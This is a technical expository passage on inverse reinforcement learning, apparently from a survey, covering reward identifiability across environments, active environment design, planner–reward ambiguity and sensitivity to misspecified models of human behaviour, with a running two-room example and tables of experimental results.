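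Cao and colleagues had already noted that the stability of the solution depends on how close the system of equations is to losing another rank. The second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix, σ, measures this distance. Rolland and colleagues use it to allow for errors in the transition probabilities. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments are certain to pass the test when

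σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

They also show that the number of samples needed to achieve an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε².

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes another measure, the *principal angles* between the two sets of possible shaping terms. The first angle is always zero, since both sets contain the constants. The second is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the more usefully the two environments differ. The table below gives both measures for the two rooms, with the original buttons and γ = 0.5 as the first environment. The last column shows how far the observer can misjudge a button's chance of working while the inequality above still guarantees the rank condition.

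| Second environment | Rank | Second angle | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2 | 0° | None |
| Buttons exchanged | 3 | 53° | 0.5 |
| Same buttons, γ = 0.9 | 3 | 15° | 0.09 |
| Button 2 fails 1% of the time | 3 | 0.1° | 0.001 |

The same paper gives an example in which a small angle leads to a large loss of return. The true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other, and γ is 0.9. The expert's actions have no effect in the first environment and a very slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds, but both experts are also nearly optimal for the exact opposite of the true reward. An agent trained on that opposite reward loses about 4.8 in return in a third environment.

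For experts who share a transition-independent discount factor and noise level, the paper also bounds the damage. If both experts are within e of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on it loses at most

C e / sin²(θ/2)

in any environment, where θ is the second angle and C depends on the problem. For the exchanged buttons, sin²(θ/2) is 0.2. For the faulty button it is about one in a million, so the guarantee is roughly 200,000 times weaker. C can also be enormous, because for the usual entropy bonus the paper's bound on it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). The formula is thus more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

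Experiments in a windy grid agree with this comparison. Two experts faced winds of equal strength from different directions, and the observer received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the angle larger. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked better under a new wind direction and with the actions rearranged.

A reward transfers most easily between environments that are too similar for the observer to learn much from seeing experts in both. The paper proves that a reward learned from a single expert works approximately in any environment whose largest angle to the expert's environment is small. In the two rooms, for example, an agent trained on r' still goes to R when button 2 fails 1% of the time.

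### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

All these results assume that the reward is a table of states and actions. If the observer learns a reward for transitions instead, another ambiguity arises. As the first section explained, a shaping term written on transitions, which may depend on the next state s', preserves optimal policies under any dynamics.

Changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes doesn't affect behaviour in an environment if the action's average reward there stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S'-redistribution*. For example, if an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each place has the same average as a reward of 101 for one and −99 for the other. Transitions that never occur in that environment can have any reward.

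They prove that this can leave the reward unconstrained in a new environment. For any table of numbers, some transition reward fits the old environment and gives those numbers as the average rewards in the new one, wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Exchanging the buttons changes these probabilities for both buttons in both rooms, so recordings from before the exchange don't limit what the average reward for pressing either button could be afterwards.

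*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines redistribution relative to the transition probabilities, so redistribution can change behaviour when those probabilities change. It defines shaping relative to the discount factor, so shaping on transitions can change behaviour when the discount factor changes.

Writing the reward as a table of states and actions excludes redistribution by assumption, but the table's entries still depend on the dynamics in which the observer learned them. Suppose the expert earns 1 for landing in R, wherever the previous step began. In the original rooms, pressing the button that leads to R therefore earns 1, and pressing the other earns 0. The expert presses the button that leads to R 88% of the time whether γ is 0.5 or 0.9. An observer who watches both versions recovers this table up to a constant. But an agent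 trained on it goes to L after the exchange, because the table rewards pressing particular buttons rather than landing in R.

An observer who instead watches the exchange with γ = 0.5 infers a reward of 2 for each step in R. This reward works in any environment with that discount factor, because a reward of 1 for landing is worth the same as a reward of 2 one step later. The rank is 3 both with two discount factors and with two sets of dynamics, but the observer can tell that the expert cares about the room only from the second pair.

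### Fixing the missing numbers by assumption

An observer who sees only one environment can still transfer a reward by assuming values for the n missing numbers. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an *anchor*, which specifies the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Economists often use a simple version in which one action, such as not buying anything, has a reward of zero in every state.

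The choice of anchor can determine where the agent goes. Suppose the observer of the two rooms assumes that button 1, which does nothing, earns 0 in both. The reward that fits the recordings then gives 1 for pressing button 2 in L and −1 for pressing it in R. Before the exchange, this rewards entering R and penalises leaving it. After the exchange, button 2 keeps the agent where it is, so the agent can earn 1 on every step by pressing it in L. With the correct anchor (0 for button 1 in L and 1 in R), the observer would recover the true reward.

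Hao and colleagues study how to estimate the new policy from limited data for a given anchor. Solving the equations for the old and new environments together makes the result less sensitive to certain errors in the old environment than learning the reward first and then using it. Neither approach can correct a wrong anchor, because both approximate the same solution.

### What the observer must already know

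The rank condition concerns only the environments, but to use it the observer must also know the noise level, the discount factors and the transition probabilities. As with one expert, an error in a noise level that both experts share only rescales the reward. If their noise levels differ, an error in the ratio between them can distort more than the scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends its transfer guarantees to experts who do not fit the assumed model, including when the assumed noise level is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to the experts' suboptimality.

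The choice of entropy matters less, because Rolland and colleagues show that their results hold for other strongly convex ways of modelling random choice, though it remains open whether any of them describes people well. The recordings can all come from one person who adapts as the environment changes, which makes the approach attractive in economics, where conditions change constantly.

However, the expert must have adapted to the change. Suppose someone swaps the buttons without telling the person who likes R, and that person still presses 2 in L and 1 in R 73% of the time. The two policies are then identical, and the equations give d₁ = d₂ = 0. The observer recovers r' and concludes that this person cares about the buttons.

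The observer can also get the same recordings when the shared-reward assumption is false. If the person watched after the exchange is someone else, who likes L and knows what the buttons do, that person also presses 2 in L and 1 in R 73% of the time. The observer again recovers r', which describes neither person.

Two rooms with two buttons give four equations with a rank of three, so there is only one consistency check, and both sets of recordings pass it. Larger problems allow more checks. The random environments with 18 states and 5 actions gave 90 equations with a rank of 35, which leaves 55. If the recordings fail these checks by more than sampling error can explain, at least one premise is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

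## Choosing the environments in which experts are watched

An observer who can choose what to change should choose carefully, because some changes distinguish r from r' much faster than others. In the two rooms, if button 2 were made slightly unreliable, it would take about 800,000 presses to tell r from r'. If someone swaps the buttons instead, ten presses typically favour r by about 100 to 1.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments in which the expert acts. They assume that the expert always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. They separate the ambiguity that no environment can remove, such as the scale of the reward, from the ambiguity that watching the expert in other environments could remove.

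### Offering the expert a gamble

When the observer can set any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh's algorithm starts with a knockout contest to find the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay or move to the other state in the pair, so the expert's choice shows which state is better. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. A second contest finds the worst state.

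In every other state, the expert can then stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the expert stays if the state is worth more than p. Suppose a third room, next to the first two, is worth 0.6. The expert stays there when p is 0.5 but gambles when p is 0.75 or 0.625, so three environments place the room's value between 0.5 and 0.625. Each further environment halves this range. Because p can differ from state to state, a single environment can narrow the range for every state at once.

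For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). With 100 states, 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the full range. But the expert has to make a decision in nearly every state of every environment, and few observers can arrange gambles like these. Amin and Singh call such power unrealistic.

They therefore also consider an observer who chooses from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards, watches the expert there, and repeats. This works well because an environment rules out fewer new candidates the more the observer has already excluded. If n well-chosen environments can guarantee a certain reduction in volume, some environment on the list always provides at least 1/n of the reduction that remains. The greedy rule therefore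 comes close to the full reduction using only a logarithmic factor more than n environments.

An observer who can only build walls in a maze can use distance instead of probability. Suppose the expert prefers a square y that is 4 steps away to a square x that is 11 steps away. With γ = 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of what x is worth. Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on grids of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5.

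### Demonstrations only after a surprise

An agent may have to work while it is still learning what people want. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that performs one task after another for the same person. The person's reward in each task is θ + R. The agent knows R, the reward for the task itself, such as parking a car. It doesn't know θ, which represents the person's general concerns, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy earns over ε less reward per step than the best policy, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best one. Otherwise the person does nothing.

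An agent that can choose its tasks needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to find θ to within ε, however many states there are. It builds an environment where, in each state s, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. The person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive. The agent raises or lowers R(s) from task to task, so that each demonstration halves the range of possible values for θ(s) in every state at once.

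The known task reward also fixes the scale, which an optimal expert's behaviour otherwise leaves open. In the two rooms, suppose the observer pays the person who likes R an extra amount c for each step in L. The person switches to L when c exceeds 1, so a step in R must be worth 1 more than a step in L, in the units of the payment. But the person would switch at the same point under r'. Adding the same payment to r and r' doesn't change the difference between them, which is still a shaping term for these rooms. So payments alone can't distinguish r from r' while the buttons keep their effects. Amin and colleagues find a similar limit for state rewards in a fixed environment, where the agent can never detect a change to θ that shifts every policy's return equally.

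The agent has a harder job if an adversary picks the tasks. It then keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates for θ, and acts on the candidate at the centre. After a surprise, the agent knows that the demonstrated policy beats its own under the true θ, although it looked no better under the centre. This excludes everything on one side of a plane through the centre, and the agent draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown rewards, each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). No cut removes a candidate whose entries are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the cuts must eventually stop. The number of surprises is at most

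2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. An agent that chose its own tasks could meet the same standard after five demonstrations. Part of this difference is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force a number of surprises proportional to d log(1/ε) by testing one state at a time and setting the task reward so that the agent has about an even chance of choosing wrongly.

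A small number of surprises doesn't mean the agent has learned θ. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever without learning what the person would want elsewhere. The protocol also needs a person to check each policy, but only to say whether it is good enough. When the person shows a single run instead of a whole policy, Amin and colleagues have them start from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the usual start might never reach it. The agent then collects a batch of runs before each cut, which raises the bound on surprises by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

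### Regret as a guide

The volume of candidate rewards is an imperfect guide to what an observer should find out, because two candidates can differ without ever calling for different behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead measure how much return an agent might lose. Let P be the observer's belief, a probability distribution over rewards. The *Bayesian regret* of a policy π in an environment T is

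BR(T, π) = average over R drawn from P of [V\*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)],

where V\* is the best possible return under R in T and V^π is the return of π. The observer then watches the expert in the environment that solves

max over T of min over π of BR(T, π).

This is the environment where the best policy for the current belief has the largest expected loss. Because returns are linear in the reward, that policy is the optimal one for the average reward under P.

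Suppose an observer gives r and r' equal probability, and the agent starts in L. In the original rooms, one policy is optimal under both rewards, so the expected regret is 0. With the buttons exchanged, going to R and staying there loses 1 if r' is true, and staying in L loses 1 if r is true. Either policy then has an expected regret of 0.5, so the observer should exchange the buttons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximin regret is zero, an agent trained on the average reward acts optimally in every available environment. Losses are never negative, so they can average zero only if the policy loses nothing under each reward the belief still allows. The true reward must be one of these. The guarantee covers only the available environments, and it can hold even if the observer hasn't identified the reward. For example, an observer who can use only the original rooms has zero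 regret from the start but still can't tell r from r'.

The main alternative is to choose whatever most reduces uncertainty about the reward, usually measured by entropy. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that some of this uncertainty concerns states that no optimal policy visits in any available environment, so reducing it would waste the expert's time. They add that regret steers the observer towards solvable environments, because it is close to zero where the expert can achieve nothing. By contrast, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects full demonstrations by expected information gain, and warns that the shortcomings of an earlier heuristic for choosing them can prevent learning completely.

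### Two algorithms

ED-BIRL (environment design with Bayesian IRL) applies the regret rule to small problems. In each round, it samples rewards that fit the demonstrations so far, finds the environment with the highest regret for this sample, and records the expert's behavior there. It models the expert as Boltzmann-rational. The demonstrations are independent given the reward and the environments, so the algorithm multiplies their probabilities to update the distribution over rewards.

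For larger problems, ED-AIRL builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains one network to tell the expert's steps from an agent's while the agent learns to imitate the expert. The algorithm extracts the reward from the first network. For environment i, Kleine Buening and colleagues give this network the form

fᵢ(s,s') = g(s) + γhᵢ(s') − hᵢ(s).

All environments share the reward g, but each has its own shaping function hᵢ, much as each had its own value function in the previous section. The reward is defined on states alone, because the effect of an action changes with the environment.

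ED-AIRL learns one reward from each environment separately and a joint reward from all of them. It then picks the environment where an agent trained on the joint reward would lose most according to the separate rewards. This is a rough substitute for averaging over a belief about the reward, which ED-AIRL does not have. In the second round, the algorithm has data from only one environment, so its choice depends on how two training runs on the same recordings happen to differ. In later rounds, a goal that appears in none of the separate rewards adds nothing to the estimated regret, however important it is.

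### Mazes and simulated robots

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested ED-BIRL in the maze from the first section, where the expert walks to the nearest of three goals. Each goal is worth 1 and each square of lava −1. The learner can move obstacles, and sees two demonstrations in each maze it chooses. ED-BIRL placed obstacles so that the expert had to head for goals that ED-BIRL had not yet located. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and the strips of lava.

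Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, partly because some trapped the expert. In another layout, even eight random mazes were not enough, although Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the area around the expert clear. These tests illustrate the idea well, but they show individual runs, not averages.

The larger tests used a continuous maze and four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The learner could choose from 20 environments with different walls, gravity or robot bodies, and Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the results in 10 others. Every method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL spread them over five environments, or ten in the maze, and DR-AIRL (domain randomisation) did the same with environments picked at random. RIME also used randomly picked environments, but learned a single robust policy and no reward. AIRL and the two copying methods, GAIL and behavioural cloning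 (BC), used only the standard environment. The table gives average scores in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | ED-AIRL | DR-AIRL | AIRL | RIME | GAIL | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | −52 | 17 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 53 | 34 | 27 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −10 | −6 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | −4 | 110 | 130 |
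| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | −45 | 75 | 69 |

(These are the detailed scores from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives −6 for BC in Hopper, which repeats GAIL's score in HalfCheetah.)

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, watching several environments helped, but choosing them by regret did no better than choosing at random. Choosing by regret did help in the maze and in Swimmer, although the standard errors there are as large as 12 points. Copying beat every learned reward in Swimmer and Ant, so the changes to those robots were probably too mild to require a different policy. In Ant, all three reward-learning methods did worse than random, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that AIRL is known to fail on the standard Ant.

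The rewards learned in the continuous maze show more directly what the extra environments contributed. The expert had to collect several targets in any order, and in the standard environment it always took the right one, then the middle one, then the left. AIRL learned to reward this order, so if a wall blocked the right target, its reward penalised the agent for collecting the left one. ED-AIRL's reward favoured no order and still encouraged the agent to collect the remaining targets when the right one was blocked.

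### Choosing by information after all

Villin and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind environment design, again choose environments by how much information they would give about the reward. They measure how much the expert's policy in an environment would change in response to each possible change in the reward. Adding a shaping term for that environment would not change the policy. Their method cycles through all the environments until its estimate is reliable, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are most uncertain.

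They prove that, after this warm-up, the agent's worst loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments there are. Their guarantee for cycling through the environments gets worse with each redundant one. In a new environment, the agent may suffer a further loss from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and no number of demonstrations reduces this extra loss.

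In a direct comparison, each method received 100 demonstrations from ten random environments, some nearly redundant and others unusual. The worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 for Villin and colleagues' method without the warm-up, 0.136 with it, 0.165 for the regret rule, 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for watching one environment. When all ten environments differed from each other about equally, the choice of environment hardly mattered, with losses of 0.029 without the warm-up and 0.032 for cycling. With a list of 100 mazes, the version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100.

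This version often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal, which the regret rule tends not to pick. In such a maze, a noisily rational expert who wanders evenly shows that all the squares within reach are equally good. In the two-room example, if someone disconnects both buttons, the person in L would press each half the time under r, while under r' they would still press button 2 in 73% of cases. The regret is zero, because pressing 2 in L and 1 in R is optimal under both rewards, but the recordings would still distinguish the two rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that unsolvable environments yield no information is easier to defend in their own setting, where the reward depends only on the state, so an expert who can't move gets the same reward whatever they do.

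### What a new environment costs

Active methods make sense when changing the environment is easier than getting more of the expert's time. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention moving objects, adding obstacles and asking a driver to use another car or drive at another time of day. Amin and Singh suggest rearranging a mouse's maze. A robotics laboratory can change the weight or friction of the objects that a person handles by remote control. Researchers cannot alter a national economy or a lake in this way, so those who study firms or dam operators have to wait for conditions to change.

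Waiting for the environment to change naturally can be enough if past changes resemble the ones the agent will face. Someone who watched Rolland and colleagues' firm in two environments could predict how it would invest if productivity fluctuated more, but not if investment turned into capital differently, because that process was the same in both environments. An observer who relies on natural changes also has to estimate the new transition probabilities, while someone who builds the environment may already know them.

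Adding a demonstrator in the old environment may take much less effort than setting up a new environment, but no number of extra demonstrators removes the shaping term. If the agent will work elsewhere, the first well-chosen change of environment is therefore worth far more than the extra demonstrations the same effort could provide.

Because changing the environment takes work, it makes sense to collect many demonstrations before the next change. Villin and colleagues' bound depends only on the total number of demonstrations, as long as the number from each round stays within a limit. With 20 identifiable parameters and 10 steps per demonstration, that limit is at least 2,000 demonstrations. They also describe a version that selects all the environments in advance, for observers who can't alternate between watching the expert and changing the environment.

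The regret rule also requires a lot of computation. The number of policies ED-AIRL has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine for each robot. Villin and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing policies already computed to estimate the reward.

All these experiments used simulated experts that were already optimal or well trained in each new environment. A person needs time to get used to a changed car or machine, and anyone who records them too early will mistake old habits for preferences, as with the person who didn't know that the buttons had changed. Each new environment therefore requires practice time, which counts of demonstrations don't include. In a simulator, the environment is easy to change and practice is safe, but a driver who can't get hurt may take risks that they would avoid on a road.

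## Telling a mistake from a different aim

Even an observer who can arrange any environment has to assume something about how experts choose actions based on what they want. The observer might assume that experts always choose the best action, make random errors, or fall short of the best expert by a known amount. If the assumption is wrong, the observer can infer the wrong reward from perfect data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the expert's way of choosing, so the observer cannot avoid the assumption by inferring both from behaviour.

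### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between reward and behaviour a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. An explanation of a policy π is a planner p and a reward R for which p(R) = π. The observer in their setting already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data wouldn't help.

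Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy π, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the theorem means that behaviour can rule out a reward only if we assume something about the planner.

They single out three explanations that fit any policy. For a person who always presses 2 in L and 1 in R, these are:

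| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always makes these presses | 0 for everything | Has habits but wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of these presses, 0 for the others | Likes pressing these buttons |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of these presses, 0 for the others | Hates these presses and makes them anyway |

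The reward in the second row is r' from the first section, apart from its scale and an added constant. Observing the expert in a second environment can show that this reward is wrong, unless we allow the reward to depend also on how the buttons are wired.

Changing the environment cannot rule out a fourth explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. If p and the reward R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel.

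Suppose a person presses 1 in L and 2 in R. This person may want L and be good at getting it, or may want R and always act to get the lowest possible return. If each step in the preferred room earns 1, the two rewards add up to 1 at every step, and the two returns add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 over any run, so whatever maximises one return minimises the other. This is true whatever the buttons do, so swapping them or making them unreliable never helps tell the two explanations apart.

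Random errors don't separate them either, because a noisy planner also has an opposite that makes the same errors at the same rates. With data from two environments that pass the rank test, we can identify the reward up to a constant if we assume a particular planner, but assuming the opposite planner gives the opposite reward.

An agent trained on r' fails only in some environments, while an agent that mistakes one of these two people for the other gets the lowest possible return in all of them. An agent that starts in L and doesn't know which room the person wants loses 1 if it settles in the wrong one. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected loss is 0.5 whichever room the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues (2017): for any policy, some reward makes the agent's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

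### Why simplicity is not enough

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

A very short program can produce the policy by applying an explanation's planner to its reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, a short program can also construct each of the three explanations in the table, which puts them among the simplest available. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes little code too, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally complex.

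How short an explanation is depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, so the argument applies only to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. Small differences in length can also matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But whether "maximise" or "minimise" has the shorter program is an accident of the language, so it is not evidence about the person.

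Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable explanation has to include the strength of each bias, which can vary. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. These examples make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the correct explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

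Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold when the measure includes running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each explanation in the table has a very simple planner, a very simple reward, or both.

### What people assume about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would seriously believe a person always does the worst possible thing, and they note that people routinely judge each other's aims and often agree. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result shows that observation and a preference for simplicity cannot replace these assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are wrong or hard to state.

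A weak assumption can rule out an absurd explanation. If the observer knows that the person in the two rooms does better than someone who presses at random, the person can't be getting the lowest possible return. In realistic problems, however, most plausible explanations lie between perfect competence and perfect failure, and many of them remain possible under this assumption.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision might provide more information. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards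 or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know what each variable stood for, which is much harder with a human brain.

Biases can even help an observer who knows what they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth. An optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

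### Impatience and false beliefs

Impatience can look like a lack of interest. Suppose a person in L has to pay a fee to move to R, where each step earns 1. If γ is 0.5, R is worth 2 on arrival and 1 a step earlier, so the person pays any fee below 1. If γ is 0.3, the person pays only fees below 0.43. An observer who thinks γ is 0.5 when it is 0.3 would conclude that each step in R earns 0.43. That reward fits the person's choices at any fee the observer tries.

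People also don't discount future rewards at a constant rate. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but sometimes prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. In their navigation example, a person who discounts in this way sets out for a large reward, reaches a smaller one on the way and stays there. To an observer who assumes a constant rate, the person seems to have wanted the smaller reward all along.

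The same researchers describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who instead blamed the late nights and missed deadline on an excessive love of short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

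A false belief can make the inferred reward the opposite of the true one. If a person wants to be in R but mixes up the buttons, they stay in L and leave R. To an observer who knows what the buttons do, the person appears to be competently seeking L.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity for an agent's whole model of the world, including how its actions affect things and what it values. The paper examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation given what remains unknown, rather than trying to list every model that fits the observed behaviour.

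Behaviour can also look like a mistake when it serves an aim that the observer has left out of the model. A driver who lifts off the accelerator on a straight may be saving fuel, but seems careless if the model includes only lap time and tyre wear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the features in a model inevitably miss some of what experts care about.

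### How wrong the model can be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow settings, so it matters how much error a model can tolerate. The inferred reward may not show that the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that the wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the agent's own.

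In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless when the environment stays the same. They use two standards for harmlessness, requiring the learned reward either to give the same optimal policies as the true one or to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann-rational model does well by the first standard. If an expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the learned reward has the right optimal policies. Suppose a person who wants R is often distracted in L, and presses the correct button 60% of the time there and 90% of the time in R. With a noise level of 0.5, the observer infers gaps of 0.2 in L and 1.1 in R, when both are really 0.5. Pressing 2 in L and 1 in R is still optimal under the inferred reward.

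By the second standard, the model tolerates only a wrong noise level. Starting from L, staying there actually loses 1 and always pressing 2 loses 0.33. With the inferred gaps, these losses are 0.4 and 0.73, which reverses their order. The entropy-based model also tolerates only a wrong noise level by this standard. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error by either standard.

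None of these models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small error in either can produce a distance of 0.5 between two rewards, on a scale where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means they rank them in reverse. In their 2022 paper, they had thought that small errors would probably do little harm.

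The shaping term is responsible, because it can be arbitrarily large and cancels only for the discount factor that the observer assumed. Suppose γ is 0.5 in the two rooms and the observer believes it is 0.49. The following reward then fits the noisy expert's behaviour perfectly:

| Room | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | −0.5 | 29.4 |
| R | −30.6 | −60.5 |

With γ = 0.49, the large numbers cancel and the gap for each wrong button is 0.5, which is correct. With γ = 0.5, they leave a penalty of 0.6 for each arrival in R, and an agent trained on this reward goes to L and stays there. A small error in the transition probabilities can have a similar effect, because the shaping term also depends on them.

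But the entries in this table span a range of about 90, while those of the true reward span a range of 1. If the observer had considered only rewards between 0 and 1, the part that fails to cancel could have been at most about 0.02, too small to matter against gaps of 0.5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. The theorem is therefore a good reason to limit the size of the reward, but it only weakly supports expecting disaster whenever the discount factor is slightly off.

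They also prove that small changes in behaviour can produce the largest possible error. A person for whom each step in R is worth 0.001 more than each step in L presses the button that leads to R 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference presses it 49.975% of the time. Both preferences are weak compared with the noise in their choices, but the distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum, because the scale counts any reversal as a complete failure, however little is at stake.

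*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a related result for problems with continuous actions, where even tiny errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes somewhat more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but more accurate models caused smaller errors.

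Villin and colleagues guarantee transfer for experts who don't fit the assumed model only if one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A person who wants R but mixes up the buttons doesn't meet this condition, because the reward that explains their presses favours the other room.

### Learning how people err

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. That assumption alone isn't enough, since someone who always does the worst thing also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

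Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they first trained the planner on those tasks, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that explained behaviour in the other tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

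The tests used 8,000 demonstrations in grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties in seven squares of each grid. The simulated demonstrators included an optimal one and five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, each with and without random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent obtained by acting on the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
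|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network that assumes random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Exact planning, assuming optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner without either assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than using the same network with a fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed this benefit, because exact planning did much better with the optimal demonstrator. Exact planning also did better with all five biased demonstrators who made no random errors. But it obtained only 8.7% with the demonstrator whose only fault was random errors, so the learned planners had the higher average. An exact planner is a good choice only if the observer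 knows roughly what kind of errors to expect.

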